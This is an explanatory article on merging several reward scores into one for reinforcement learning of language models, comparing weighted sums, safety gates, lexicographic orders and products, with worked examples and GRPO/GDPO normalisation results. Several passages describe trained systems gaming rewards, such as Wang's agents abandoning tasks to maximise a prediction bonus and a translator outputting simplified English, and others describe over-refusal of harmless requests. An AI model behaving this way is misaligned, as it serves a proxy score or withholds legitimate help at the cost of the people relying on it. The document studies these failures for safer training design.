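# Combining several reward signals into one: weighted sums, safety gates, strict priority orders and products compared

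## What is combined, and the four ways of combining it

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, a grader gives the output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Companies that build language models use this method late in training, once a model can write fluent text, to shape how it answers people. They usually want an answer to help the person who asked, harm no one else, get the facts right, follow the format the user wanted, and be no longer than necessary. Developers can score each of these qualities separately, but the algorithm takes only one reward per answer, so some rule has to combine the scores into a single number.

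The choice of rule can make a system unsafe or overly cautious. If a high helpfulness score can outweigh a low safety score, training can produce a system that gives dangerous instructions because they are detailed and clear. Training can also produce a system that refuses to answer harmless questions, which researchers call over-refusal, if the rule rewards safety whether or not the answer is useful.

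### How a score changes behaviour

The policy is the system being trained. For each prompt x, it assigns every possible response y a probability, π(y | x), and samples its answer according to those probabilities. Training changes only these probabilities.

A grader is whatever produces a score for a response. It can be an ordinary program: *CONCUR* (2026), a study of training on several tasks and rewards at once, grades mathematics by whether the final answer is correct and code by the share of unit tests it passes. It can be a second language model that reads the response and judges it. Or it can be a reward model, a network that learns to predict which responses people like. To build one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which they pick. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the usual assumption is that the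 probability of picking y₁ over y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

A difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 means that about 73 per cent of people pick the first response, and a difference of 2 means about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. The formula uses only differences, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. This matters for a rule that multiplies scores or compares them with a fixed threshold, but not for one that adds up the scores of several graders, because adding a constant to every response's score doesn't change the differences between responses.

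Many current systems train on these scores with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses; the DeepSeekMath team used 64. The grader scores them all, and each response i then receives an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here n is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the mean. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response and a negative one lowers it, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage. Four responses with rewards 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 produce the same advantages, because an advantage depends on how a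 response's reward compares with the others in its group.

*RePO* (2025) points out that if every response in the group earns the same reward, the advantage is zero and the prompt contributes hardly anything to learning. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *MDP-GRPO* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A combination function, the rule that merges the scores, can itself make the advantage zero by giving every response in a group the same value, even when the responses differ.

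Developers often add a second ingredient, a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, which is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The grader is only reliable for responses like those it has seen, and the penalty keeps the policy in that region. The objective becomes

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another and β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known result about this objective, which is that the best possible policy has a closed form:

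π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by a constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy starts from the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. To see what this implies for safety, suppose that β is 0.1, that the reference policy gives a bad answer nine times in ten and a good one otherwise, and that the good answer's reward is higher by 0.5. The odds of the good answer rise by a factor of exp(5), about 148, but the bad one still appears in about 6 per cent of cases. With a gap of 1.0, its share falls to about 0.04 per cent, and no finite gap brings it to zero. The combination function therefore determines both which answer ranks higher and, through the size of the reward gap, how often the worse one still appears.

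This formula gives the optimum of an objective and does not predict where a real run will end. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, runs stop before they reach any optimum, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set β to zero, which removes the penalty. The formula is still the clearest statement of what a given reward would favour under a given penalty for drifting.

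### Why several scores

A developer could avoid combining reward signals by asking people which response they prefer overall and training on that, which is roughly how language-model training began. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, objects that a single overall score still sets priorities among helpfulness, harmlessness and other goals, but without anyone having chosen them. She links this to two familiar faults in models, agreeing with users who are wrong and refusing benign requests. Her survey has not been peer reviewed, and she attributes these faults to single-score training more confidently than her cited evidence supports, since badly weighted components could also cause them.

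The argument that separate rewards make faults easier to diagnose seems stronger. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has knocked over a vase. With a single reward, an engineer can learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 units of value lower. With separate components, the engineer can learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point, and can then judge whether the robot estimated the risk wrongly or the designers gave the dog too much weight. Similarly, if a language model refuses too often, separate scores let a developer check whether the safety grader misclassified harmless requests or the combination function rewarded refusing too highly.

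Paunova puts the cost of collecting separate human judgements for each aspect at two to three times that of collecting overall preferences, and some qualities are hard to separate. Splitting a reward into components is nevertheless common well beyond language models. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the rewards in research on self-driving cars into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. They also retell a case in which each component looks reasonable but the total does not. An obstacle blocks the road, the car loses a little reward for every moment without progress, and a collision carries a fixed penalty. After a long enough wait, the accumulated loss exceeds the collision penalty, so driving into the obstacle gives a higher total reward than waiting.

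### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks a language model how thieves open cars with keyless entry. The question is dual-use because either a worried owner or a thief might ask it. One grader scores each response for helpfulness and another scores it for safety, both from 0 to 1. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Content | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
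| A | Names the equipment and gives the steps in order | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | Explains in general terms how the trick works and how owners can guard against it | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | Declines, and adds nothing | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| D | Declines to describe the method, but lists ways to protect a car and says whom to contact after a theft | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The four answers make six pairs, and the scores alone rank only one of them, because D is as safe as C and more helpful. In each of the other five pairs, one answer is more helpful and the other is safer. The scores therefore give only a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. A, B and D form the Pareto front, the set of options in which no component can improve without another getting worse, and the scores don't determine which of the three to prefer.

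Training raises or lowers the single probability of a response, and a signed number called the advantage sets the direction and strength of the change. Two advantages with opposite signs would have to be combined into one before training could change the probability. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) frames this as a set of maximisation problems, one per reward, that generally have no common solution, and describes a weighted sum as the dominant practical approach. Any function that turns several scores into one number will do, and the weighted sum is the simplest of many. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) is therefore too narrow in treating a weighted sum as the only way for one reward to represent correctness, safety and preference together.

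Some methods put off the decision. In Rewarded Soups, which Paunova describes, developers train a separate policy for each component, then average the policies' parameters in whatever proportions they like. Each policy still learns from one number, and developers still weigh helpfulness against safety when they set the proportions.

A commenter on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's essay *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* asked whether multi-objective RL is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. Once someone has fixed the combination function, the training step is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The commenter also pointed out that, unlike with a single objective, people can inspect the separate scores and change the rule that combines them.

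### The four families

Paunova lists four kinds of combination function: linear, hierarchical, lexicographic and multiplicative. She gives formulas for the first and the last and describes the other two in a few words. Written out for a response with component scores r₁ to rₖ, they are:

| Family | Rule |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ |
| Safety gate | R = L if s < τ; otherwise R = f(r₁, …, rₖ) |
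| Lexicographic order | y ranks above y′ if y has the higher score on the first component, in order of priority, on which the two differ |
| Product | R = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × … × rₖ^wₖ |

In a weighted sum, the weights w are fixed, and their ratio determines how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, one unit of safety makes up for the loss of two units of helpfulness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent that uses tools, gives a typical example. The agent's reward is the correctness of the final answer with a weight of 1, plus a term for grounding the answer in evidence, minus penalties for cost, redundancy and actions taken. Each term counts whether or not the answer is correct.

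A safety gate compares the safety score s with a threshold τ. If s is below the threshold, the response gets a fixed low reward L, however good its other scores. Above the threshold, another function f determines the reward, often a weighted sum. Paunova's "hierarchical" heading is broader and covers designs in which one component modulates another. The most common of these is the conditional reward, which rewards a lesser component, such as brevity, only when the response has already earned the reward for a more important one, such as correctness.

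The lexicographic rule ranks responses the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. If safety is ranked first, helpfulness matters only between equally safe responses. Designers can relax this by allowing slack, a small loss of safety they accept for more helpfulness. Unlike the other three rules, this one produces a ranking, so a training algorithm needs a further step to turn ranks into rewards.

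In a product, a score near zero pulls the whole reward towards zero, and the exponents w set how strongly each component does so. The formula requires non-negative scores, but a reward model fitted to comparisons can output negative ones, so its scores need converting first.

Paunova cites no sources for the list and reports no experiment comparing the four rules, so the list sets out the options without giving evidence about which is best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five strategies. It includes the weighted sum and the lexicographic order, as Paunova does, but counts a sum of normalised scores separately and omits gates and products. Its other two strategies, maximising one reward subject to limits on the others and keeping a set of policies to choose from later, do not combine scores response by response.

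These ideas are much older than language models. Decision analysts developed multi-attribute utility theory to score options with several attributes, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) draws on that tradition in its treatment of reinforcement learning with several rewards. For lexicographic reinforcement learning, *EvoIdeator* (2026) cites 1998 work by Gábor and colleagues.

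### Single responses or averages

The same formula for R can be applied to the scores of each response or to scores averaged over many responses. In the first case, each response gets its own R, and training maximises the average R. In the second, the rule combines the averages once. The choice makes no difference for a weighted sum, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, but it can matter a great deal for the other families.

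Suppose half of a policy's responses are fully helpful but wholly unsafe, scoring (1, 0), and the other half are safe but useless, scoring (0, 1). Its average helpfulness and safety are both 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25. But each response has a product of 0, so the average product is 0. A second policy that scores (0.5, 0.5) every time has the same two averages, but its average product is 0.25. A developer who sees only the average helpfulness and safety scores cannot tell the two policies apart.

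Multiplying the average rewards can favor a different policy than averaging the products. Roijers and colleagues compare an action that leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chance and one that always leads to (1, 1). Leaving aside the discount they apply to later rewards, the product of averages is 2.25 for the first action and 1 for the second, while the average of products is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. They recommend the product of averages when the same person uses the policy many times and its results accumulate, and the average of products when each use has to stand by itself, as with patients who each go through a treatment once. Requests for dangerous instructions fit the second case, because a useless refusal to one user does not undo the harm that a detailed answer to another has made possible.

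In GRPO, the developer can combine the scores for each response separately by applying the combination function before computing advantages. Safe RLHF, which Paunova places among the constraint-based approaches, instead maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm within a limit. If a dangerous response counts as 1 unit of harm, a harmless one as 0, and the limit is 0.01, a policy that gives dangerous instructions once in every hundred responses is within the limit. A gate that classified every response correctly would give each of those dangerous responses the low reward.

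For an agent that acts in several steps, a third option is to apply the rule at each step. Suppose an agent's first action scores (1, 0) and its second (0, 1). The product is 0 at each step, but the totals over the task are (1, 1), whose product is 1. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that one problem may call for more than one of these calculations. Their example is workers who handle toxic substances, for whom a single large dose does immediate damage, while small doses do damage through the total for the month or the average over years. Similarly, an agent that deletes a database in one step and behaves safely in the next forty has a good average safety score per step, even though the later steps don't restore the database.

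## Putting the components on a common scale

A weight's effect depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. Suppose a developer weights helpfulness and safety equally, then replaces a safety grader that scores from 0 to 1 with one that scores from 0 to 10. The weights stay the same, but safety now counts ten times as much. Among the four answers about keyless cars, the general explanation (B) has the highest total on the original scales, at 1.5, and the needless bare refusal (C) has the lowest, at 1.05. With safety scored out of 10, C's total rises to 10.05 and overtakes B's 9.6. If helpfulness were scored out of 10 instead, the unsafe step-by-step instructions (A) would come first with 10.1.

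### How each family responds to a change of scale

A new grader can shift a score, by adding a constant to it, or stretch it, by multiplying it by a positive constant. In a weighted sum, a score r with weight w that becomes ar + b contributes

w(ar + b) = (wa)r + wb

In a weighted sum, multiplying a component by a has the same effect as multiplying its weight w by a. Adding b to the component adds the same wb to every response's total reward, so it changes neither the ranking nor GRPO's advantages.

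With products, by contrast, stretching a score's scale multiplies every response's product by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking, but shifting the scale can change it. Answers A to D have products of 0.1, 0.54, 0.05 and 0.4, so B comes first. Adding 2 to every helpfulness score changes the products to 0.3, 2.34, 2.05 and 2.4. D now beats B, and C, the bare refusal, goes from below A to far above it. This matters in practice because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so two models that fit the same human judgements equally well can rank responses differently once their scores are multiplied by another score. Negative scores are worse still, because two of them multiply to a positive. A response with −2 for helpfulness and −3 for safety has a product of 6, above the 4 of a response that scores 2 on both.

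A lexicographic order compares scores only within one component, so its ranking stays the same under any change that keeps those scores in order, including uneven changes such as taking logarithms. This is no longer true with slack, because slack is measured in the same units as the scores. With a slack of 0.15 on safety, B and D count as equally safe and B wins on helpfulness. If safety is scored out of 10 and the slack is still 0.15, the two differ by a full point and D wins.

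If a developer rescales a safety score, the gate works as before only if they also rescale its threshold. A threshold of 0.5 rejects answer A, whose safety score is 0.1. On a scale out of 10, that score becomes 1, and A passes if the threshold is still 0.5. The training code would then reward dangerous answers without raising an error. The low reward L also has to be lower than any reward a passing response can get. If L is 0 and the passing responses get their reward from a model that can output −2, an unsafe answer can get a higher reward than a safe but mediocre one.

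| Family | Adding a constant to one score | Multiplying one score by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No effect on the ranking | Same as changing the weight |
| Safety gate | Moves responses across the threshold unless it shifts too | Moves responses across the threshold unless it stretches too |
| Lexicographic order | No effect | No effect, unless there is slack |
| Product | Can change the ranking | No effect on the ranking |

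### Why the component with the larger spread dominates

Giving two graders the same range doesn't give them the same influence. GRPO learns from differences between the responses to one prompt, so a component that hardly varies within the group hardly affects training, whatever its range. To see how much each one counts, write zᵢ for a component's standardised score, its distance from the group's mean divided by its standard deviation σᵢ. If the developer adds the weighted scores first and normalises the total, the advantage works out as

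A = (w₁σ₁/σ) z₁ + … + (wₖσₖ/σ) zₖ

where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted total. A component's effective weight is therefore its stated weight times its spread.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the corresponding result for correlations. When the components are equally weighted and uncorrelated, each component's correlation with the advantage is σᵢ/σ. They simulate two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The formula gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98, so training would follow the second reward almost exclusively.

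They also test this on a small artificial problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards. The rewards have the same underlying averages but noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also falls as the first rises. Over five random seeds, GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all.

Their translation experiment shows how this can harm a language model. They trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability reward varied more. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In the example they print, the model returns a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese, and the readability grader scores it at 0.99. A separate judging model preferred the trained model's translations to the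 original model's only 35.6 per cent of the time. But it preferred the GRPO versions of the other two models to their originals.

Spread also differs from prompt to prompt. On a request for a cake recipe, every answer may score between 0.98 and 1 for safety, so helpfulness determines the advantages. On a dual-use question, safety scores may range from 0.1 to 1. Measuring spread over all prompts together can hide this difference, because a component may vary greatly between prompts but barely among the answers to any one prompt.

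### Normalising each component first

The usual remedy is to standardise each component within the group, multiply by the weights and then add. The spreads then drop out of the formula above, and each component enters with the weight the developer stated. Shifting or stretching a grader's scores also has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes any shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes any stretch. In the Llama translation experiment, this raised readability only slightly, to 0.69, but accuracy reached 0.66 and the judge preferred the result to the original model 68.8 per cent of the time.

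Standardised scores suit sums but not gates or products, because they measure how a response compares with its group rather than how good it is. If every answer in a group is dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets a positive standardised safety score, and a gate set at zero would let it through. In a product, two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a response that is below average on both components gets a positive result. For gates and products, the developer has to combine the raw scores and normalise afterwards.

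*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, popularised per-component normalisation with a small example. Two responses each receive two rewards that can be 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71 (dividing by n − 1), which gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response earns both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71, so earning two rewards has no more effect than earning one.

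GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the sums are −0.71 and 0.71, because the other reward is equal for both responses and contributes nothing. If the second response earns both rewards, the sums are −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then normalises these sums over the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Some runs failed to converge without this step.

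Liu and colleagues say that GDPO also separates responses with equal totals, but their example doesn't support this. In it, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so each has a total of 1. The standardised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second. With equal weights, these scores cancel and every response still has an advantage of zero.

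The claim does hold in the general case. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study of image captioning, proves it for scores on a continuous scale. If all the responses in a group except one are held fixed and the developer adds the scores first, that response affects the group's mean and standard deviation only through its total score, so its advantage also depends only on that total. Every combination of scores with the same total therefore has the same effect on training. If the developer normalises first, the advantage is a sum of separate functions, one for each component, and two combinations with the same total usually get different advantages.

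The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that adding the components before normalising them is a mistake. A developer who sets an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety has decided that certain combinations are equally good, so giving them equal advantages follows that decision. Normalising first also gives many different combinations the same number. It only changes which combinations count as equal, and that change differs from prompt to prompt, depending on how much each component varies there.

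### What the training experiments found

In their tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per question. One reward, either 0 or 1, checked the format. The other ranged from −3 to 3 and measured whether the model called the right tools with the right inputs. Over five runs, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 30.2 per cent with GRPO to 32.8 per cent with GDPO, and its rate of correct format rose from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. For the larger model, accuracy rose from 39.2 to 40.9 per cent and correct format from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent.

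The mathematics experiment used two competing rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Three models trained for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. The table gives their results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where "before" means before this training.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
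|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but neither method raised accuracy on AIME above its starting point. Learning to give shorter answers lowered the models' accuracy on the hardest problems, though by less under GDPO. On easier benchmarks the two methods were often within a percentage point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead. With the smallest model, both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps. A coding experiment added a third reward for programs that run without errors.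 Pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer faulty programs and fewer overlong answers.

Two studies from May 2026 removed per-component normalisation from their own methods to see what it contributed, and both found larger effects than Liu and colleagues did. Ye and colleagues trained a captioning model on three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, coverage and good writing. The untrained model scored 43.3 on a benchmark of correctness and completeness. Training with the full method raised the score to 52.0, but adding the rewards before normalising them lowered it to 38.0 and shortened the average caption from 131 to 96 tokens. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine distinctions between rewards. The results would also fit a case where the accuracy reward dominated the other two, since a short caption contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

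Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models on mathematics without an answer key. One reward measured how many of the sampled answers agreed, from 0 to 1, and the other measured the model's confidence in its own words, on a larger scale. When they added the rewards before normalising, accuracy fell, and the confidence reward influenced training about ten times as strongly as the agreement reward. Normalising each reward before adding them kept accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, between 65 and 73 per cent through step 200. But between steps 240 and 260 it fell from 56.6 to 1.1 per cent, and the team needed a further penalty to keep training stable. Both rewards could be gamed, and balancing them only delayed the collapse. Each of these results comes from a single run.

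*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain from GDPO, which improved average accuracy in answering questions about images by 2 per cent over GRPO. The paper also points out a second weakness of adding components before normalizing them. If two components tend to move in opposite directions, as helpfulness and safety can on dual-use questions, their sum varies less than either does, and dividing by its small standard deviation enlarges whatever differences remain, including noise. For example, if two scores each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and their correlation is −0.95, their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.09.

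None of these experiments included a safety score, so their support for using the method on safety is indirect.

### When a small weight makes no difference

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) found that a very small weight can completely fail to limit the harm a secondary reward does, although developers often rely on one for this purpose. The experiments used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text. The agent received 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. Because success was rare early in training, Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. This reward equaled 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy at each step, so it could add at most 0.1 over a whole task, a hundredth of the reward for success.

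The agents nevertheless stopped completing tasks. They ended up in situations where nothing unexpected happened and predicted their observations almost perfectly. (The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't just stay in a dark room.) Wang then tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which gave final success rates of 1, 0 and 1 per cent.

The coefficient had no effect because normalisation cancelled it. Suppose every attempt in a group fails. All of them receive the same task reward C, and attempt i also receives λsᵢ, where λ is the coefficient and sᵢ is its prediction score. The mean reward is C + λs̄ and the standard deviation is λσₛ, so

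Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

With prediction scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.01. The largest advantages Wang measured were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 for the three coefficients, with no trend. They could be so far above 1 because the software normalised all the steps of the four attempts together. This pooled up to 200 values, and a single value among that many can lie far from the mean.

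The cancellation holds only while the secondary reward varies more than anything else in the group, including a penalty for invalid actions and the constant of 0.000001 that prevents division by zero. A small enough coefficient would eventually break this condition, but a tenfold cut did not come close. Wang tested the explanation directly by removing only the division by the standard deviation, and performance returned to the level of training without the prediction reward. The result comes from a preprint by one researcher and covers one kind of secondary reward, but the algebra is general.

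The same thing can happen when every response succeeds. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies correctness by a factor that shrinks slightly with each token of reasoning. In a group of correct answers, rewards differ only slightly, because of length, and normalisation turns those differences into full-sized advantages. The study's remedy is again to subtract the mean without dividing. Because this reward is a product, the example shows that the problem can affect products as well as weighted sums.

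A reward with a small weight can undermine safety training when all the answers in a group have the same safety score. If a model complies with a dangerous request in every sampled answer and the grader gives each a 0, a formatting reward with a weight of 0.01 can determine the advantages. Training would then reinforce the best-formatted dangerous answer.

However, removing the division doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues tried it in their tool-calling experiment, the model's rate of correct format fell to 0 per cent over five runs. The division had probably been enlarging the format reward whenever all the responses called the tools equally well, and the model probably needed that larger reward to learn the format. In Wang's experiments, the division enlarged a reward that led the agent away from its task. The division affects the algorithm in the same way in both cases, and whether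 it helps depends on whether the developer wants the secondary reward to dominate when the main one doesn't vary.

Per-component normalisation standardises each reward before applying its weight, so a secondary reward with a weight of 0.01 contributes about 0.01 to the advantage even when it is the only one that varies. GDPO's final step, which normalises over the batch, can undo this. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with only one reward, this step cancels the weight. The same follows for several rewards if only one of them varies anywhere in the batch. This is rarer than a group of four failures because a batch usually mixes easy and hard prompts, but it could occur early in training on very hard tasks.

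### What normalising each component costs

Standardising gives a component the same influence whether its scores vary widely or hardly at all. When they hardly vary, much of the variation may be noise from the grader. Suppose four answers to a harmless question score as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
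| 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.27 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.99 | −0.83 | −0.37 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.00 | −1.11 | 0.22 |

The last column leaves out GDPO's batch step. The most helpful answer gets the largest advantage if the developer adds the components first, but if the developer normalises first, training discourages that answer and reinforces the nearly useless fourth one, because of a 0.03 difference in safety that may mean nothing. Normalising first makes one unit of safety offset about 30 units of helpfulness in this group, but only about 0.9 among the four answers about keyless cars. Per-component normalisation can therefore push a model towards over-refusal on harmless requests, where safety scores are all high.

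*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training agents, proves a version of this for a single reward. Dividing by the standard deviation sets a lower limit on the noise in each update, and this limit is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. If the standard deviation is ten times smaller, the limit is a hundred times higher, other things being equal. GDPO divides each component in the same way.

Chen and colleagues say that the small constant in the denominator stabilises a nearly constant component. It does so if the scores are identical, because the numerator is then zero. But in the table above, safety has a standard deviation of 0.011, and adding 0.000001 to that makes no noticeable difference.

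A small spread can be a real signal rather than noise. If a safety grader gives 1 to fifteen answers and 0 to the sixteenth, standardising gives the failure a score of −3.9 and each of the others about 0.26. This large penalty is useful if the failed answer is dangerous, but it is just as large if the grader has misread a harmless one. Per-component normalisation therefore makes the accuracy of the safety grader matter more.

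Putting the components on a common scale also reduces the main reward's share as a developer adds others. Ichihara and colleagues show that with k uncorrelated components and equal weights, each component has a correlation of 1/√k with the advantage. They present this as fair to each reward and as making manual tuning unnecessary, but equal influence is itself a choice of weights. With five components, correctness or safety would have a correlation of 0.45 with the advantage. Giving that component a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 1 would raise its correlation to 0.89.

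The practitioner's log in *What Broke & Why* records four attempts with variants of GDPO, all of which did worse than a baseline that made secondary rewards depend on correctness. The first attempt normalised five components separately, and *What Broke & Why* attributes its failure to a diluted correctness signal. The evidence is thin because one of the other attempts was unstable and another ran out of memory, so software faults may explain part of the result. Still, the results show that the gains in the published experiments don't carry over automatically to systems with more rewards.

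### Checks before combining

A developer can find most of these problems by recording the raw scores before combining them.

1. Sample groups of responses from the model that is about to be trained, using ordinary, borderline and dangerous prompts, and keep the three kinds of prompt separate. Sixteen responses per prompt show much more about spread than four.
2. Record each component's mean, lowest and highest score. These show whether a gate's threshold falls where the developer intended, whether its low reward really is the lowest, and whether a product will meet negative numbers.
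3. Record each component's standard deviation within groups, and the share of groups in which it is close to zero. For a sum normalised afterwards, multiply each standard deviation by the component's weight to get its real influence. For components normalised separately, score the same responses twice. If the two sets of scores differ from each other as much as the responses do, the developer should leave that component out for those prompts or divide it by a fixed number measured over many prompts.
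4. Record the correlation between each pair of components. Two graders that measure nearly the same thing count twice. If helpfulness and level of detail rise and fall together exactly and safety is independent of both, equal weights after normalisation give safety a correlation of 0.45 with the advantage and the other two 0.89. *CorrGRPO* (2026) calculates such correlations across each batch and uses them to rescale the updates, leaving out components that are constant in the batch.

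The developer should repeat these measurements during training, since the spreads change as the model learns. A format reward may vary a great deal on the first day and be constant by the third. The developer should also record the spread of each reward, not just its average. Wang's runs logged only the batch averages of the prediction reward, so Wang could not tell from the logs how much of the spread came from it. Wang also built a warning rule based on tracking variance. It flagged all three collapses held back for testing, 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs.

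## Weighted sums: choosing the weights and what they can reach

To use a weighted sum, a developer has to decide how much each component is worth relative to the others. They can do this by judgement, by measuring how reliable the graders are, or by setting a limit on harm and adjusting the weight during training to meet it.

### Weights as exchange rates

If helpfulness has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, one unit of helpfulness makes up for the loss of w/(1 − w) units of safety. Among the four answers about keyless cars, the step-by-step instructions (A) score 0.4 higher on helpfulness than the general explanation (B) and 0.8 lower on safety. A therefore has the higher weighted sum when one unit of helpfulness is worth more than two units of safety, which happens when w is greater than two thirds.

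| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | D |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.52 | A |

The refusal with useful advice (D) comes first when w is below one third, and B comes first when w is between one third and two thirds. The bare refusal (C) never comes first if helpfulness has any weight, because D is just as safe and more helpful.

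The order of the losing answers matters too. At equal weights A scores 0.55 and C scores 0.525, so a dangerous answer beats a refusal. If the policy's samples are all like A or C because it hasn't yet learned to write answers like B and D, training will reinforce the dangerous ones. The gap is only 0.025, but GRPO's normalisation turns it into a full-sized advantage. C ranks above A only if w is below about 0.49, and a developer who checks only the winning answer would miss this threshold.

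In a weighted sum, a gain on one component can compensate for a loss on another. When both scores lie between 0 and 1, a large enough safety weight can stop helpfulness from making up for a dangerous answer's low safety score. But a reward model's helpfulness score has no fixed upper limit, so whatever the weight, a dangerous response that is rated helpful enough can still get a higher total than a safe one.

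Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the driving studies they reviewed simply add the rewards, which gives safety the same weight as progress. Many of the studies also use one fixed penalty for every collision, so a bump at low speed gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. A safety grader that outputs only 0 or 1 has the same fault, because it takes the same gain in helpfulness to offset an insult as to offset a recipe for a nerve agent. Changing the weight can't correct this, because the score is the same however bad the harm is.

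### The case for adding

Weighted sums are easy to understand and debug. Each component has one weight, and doubling that weight doubles the component's contribution.

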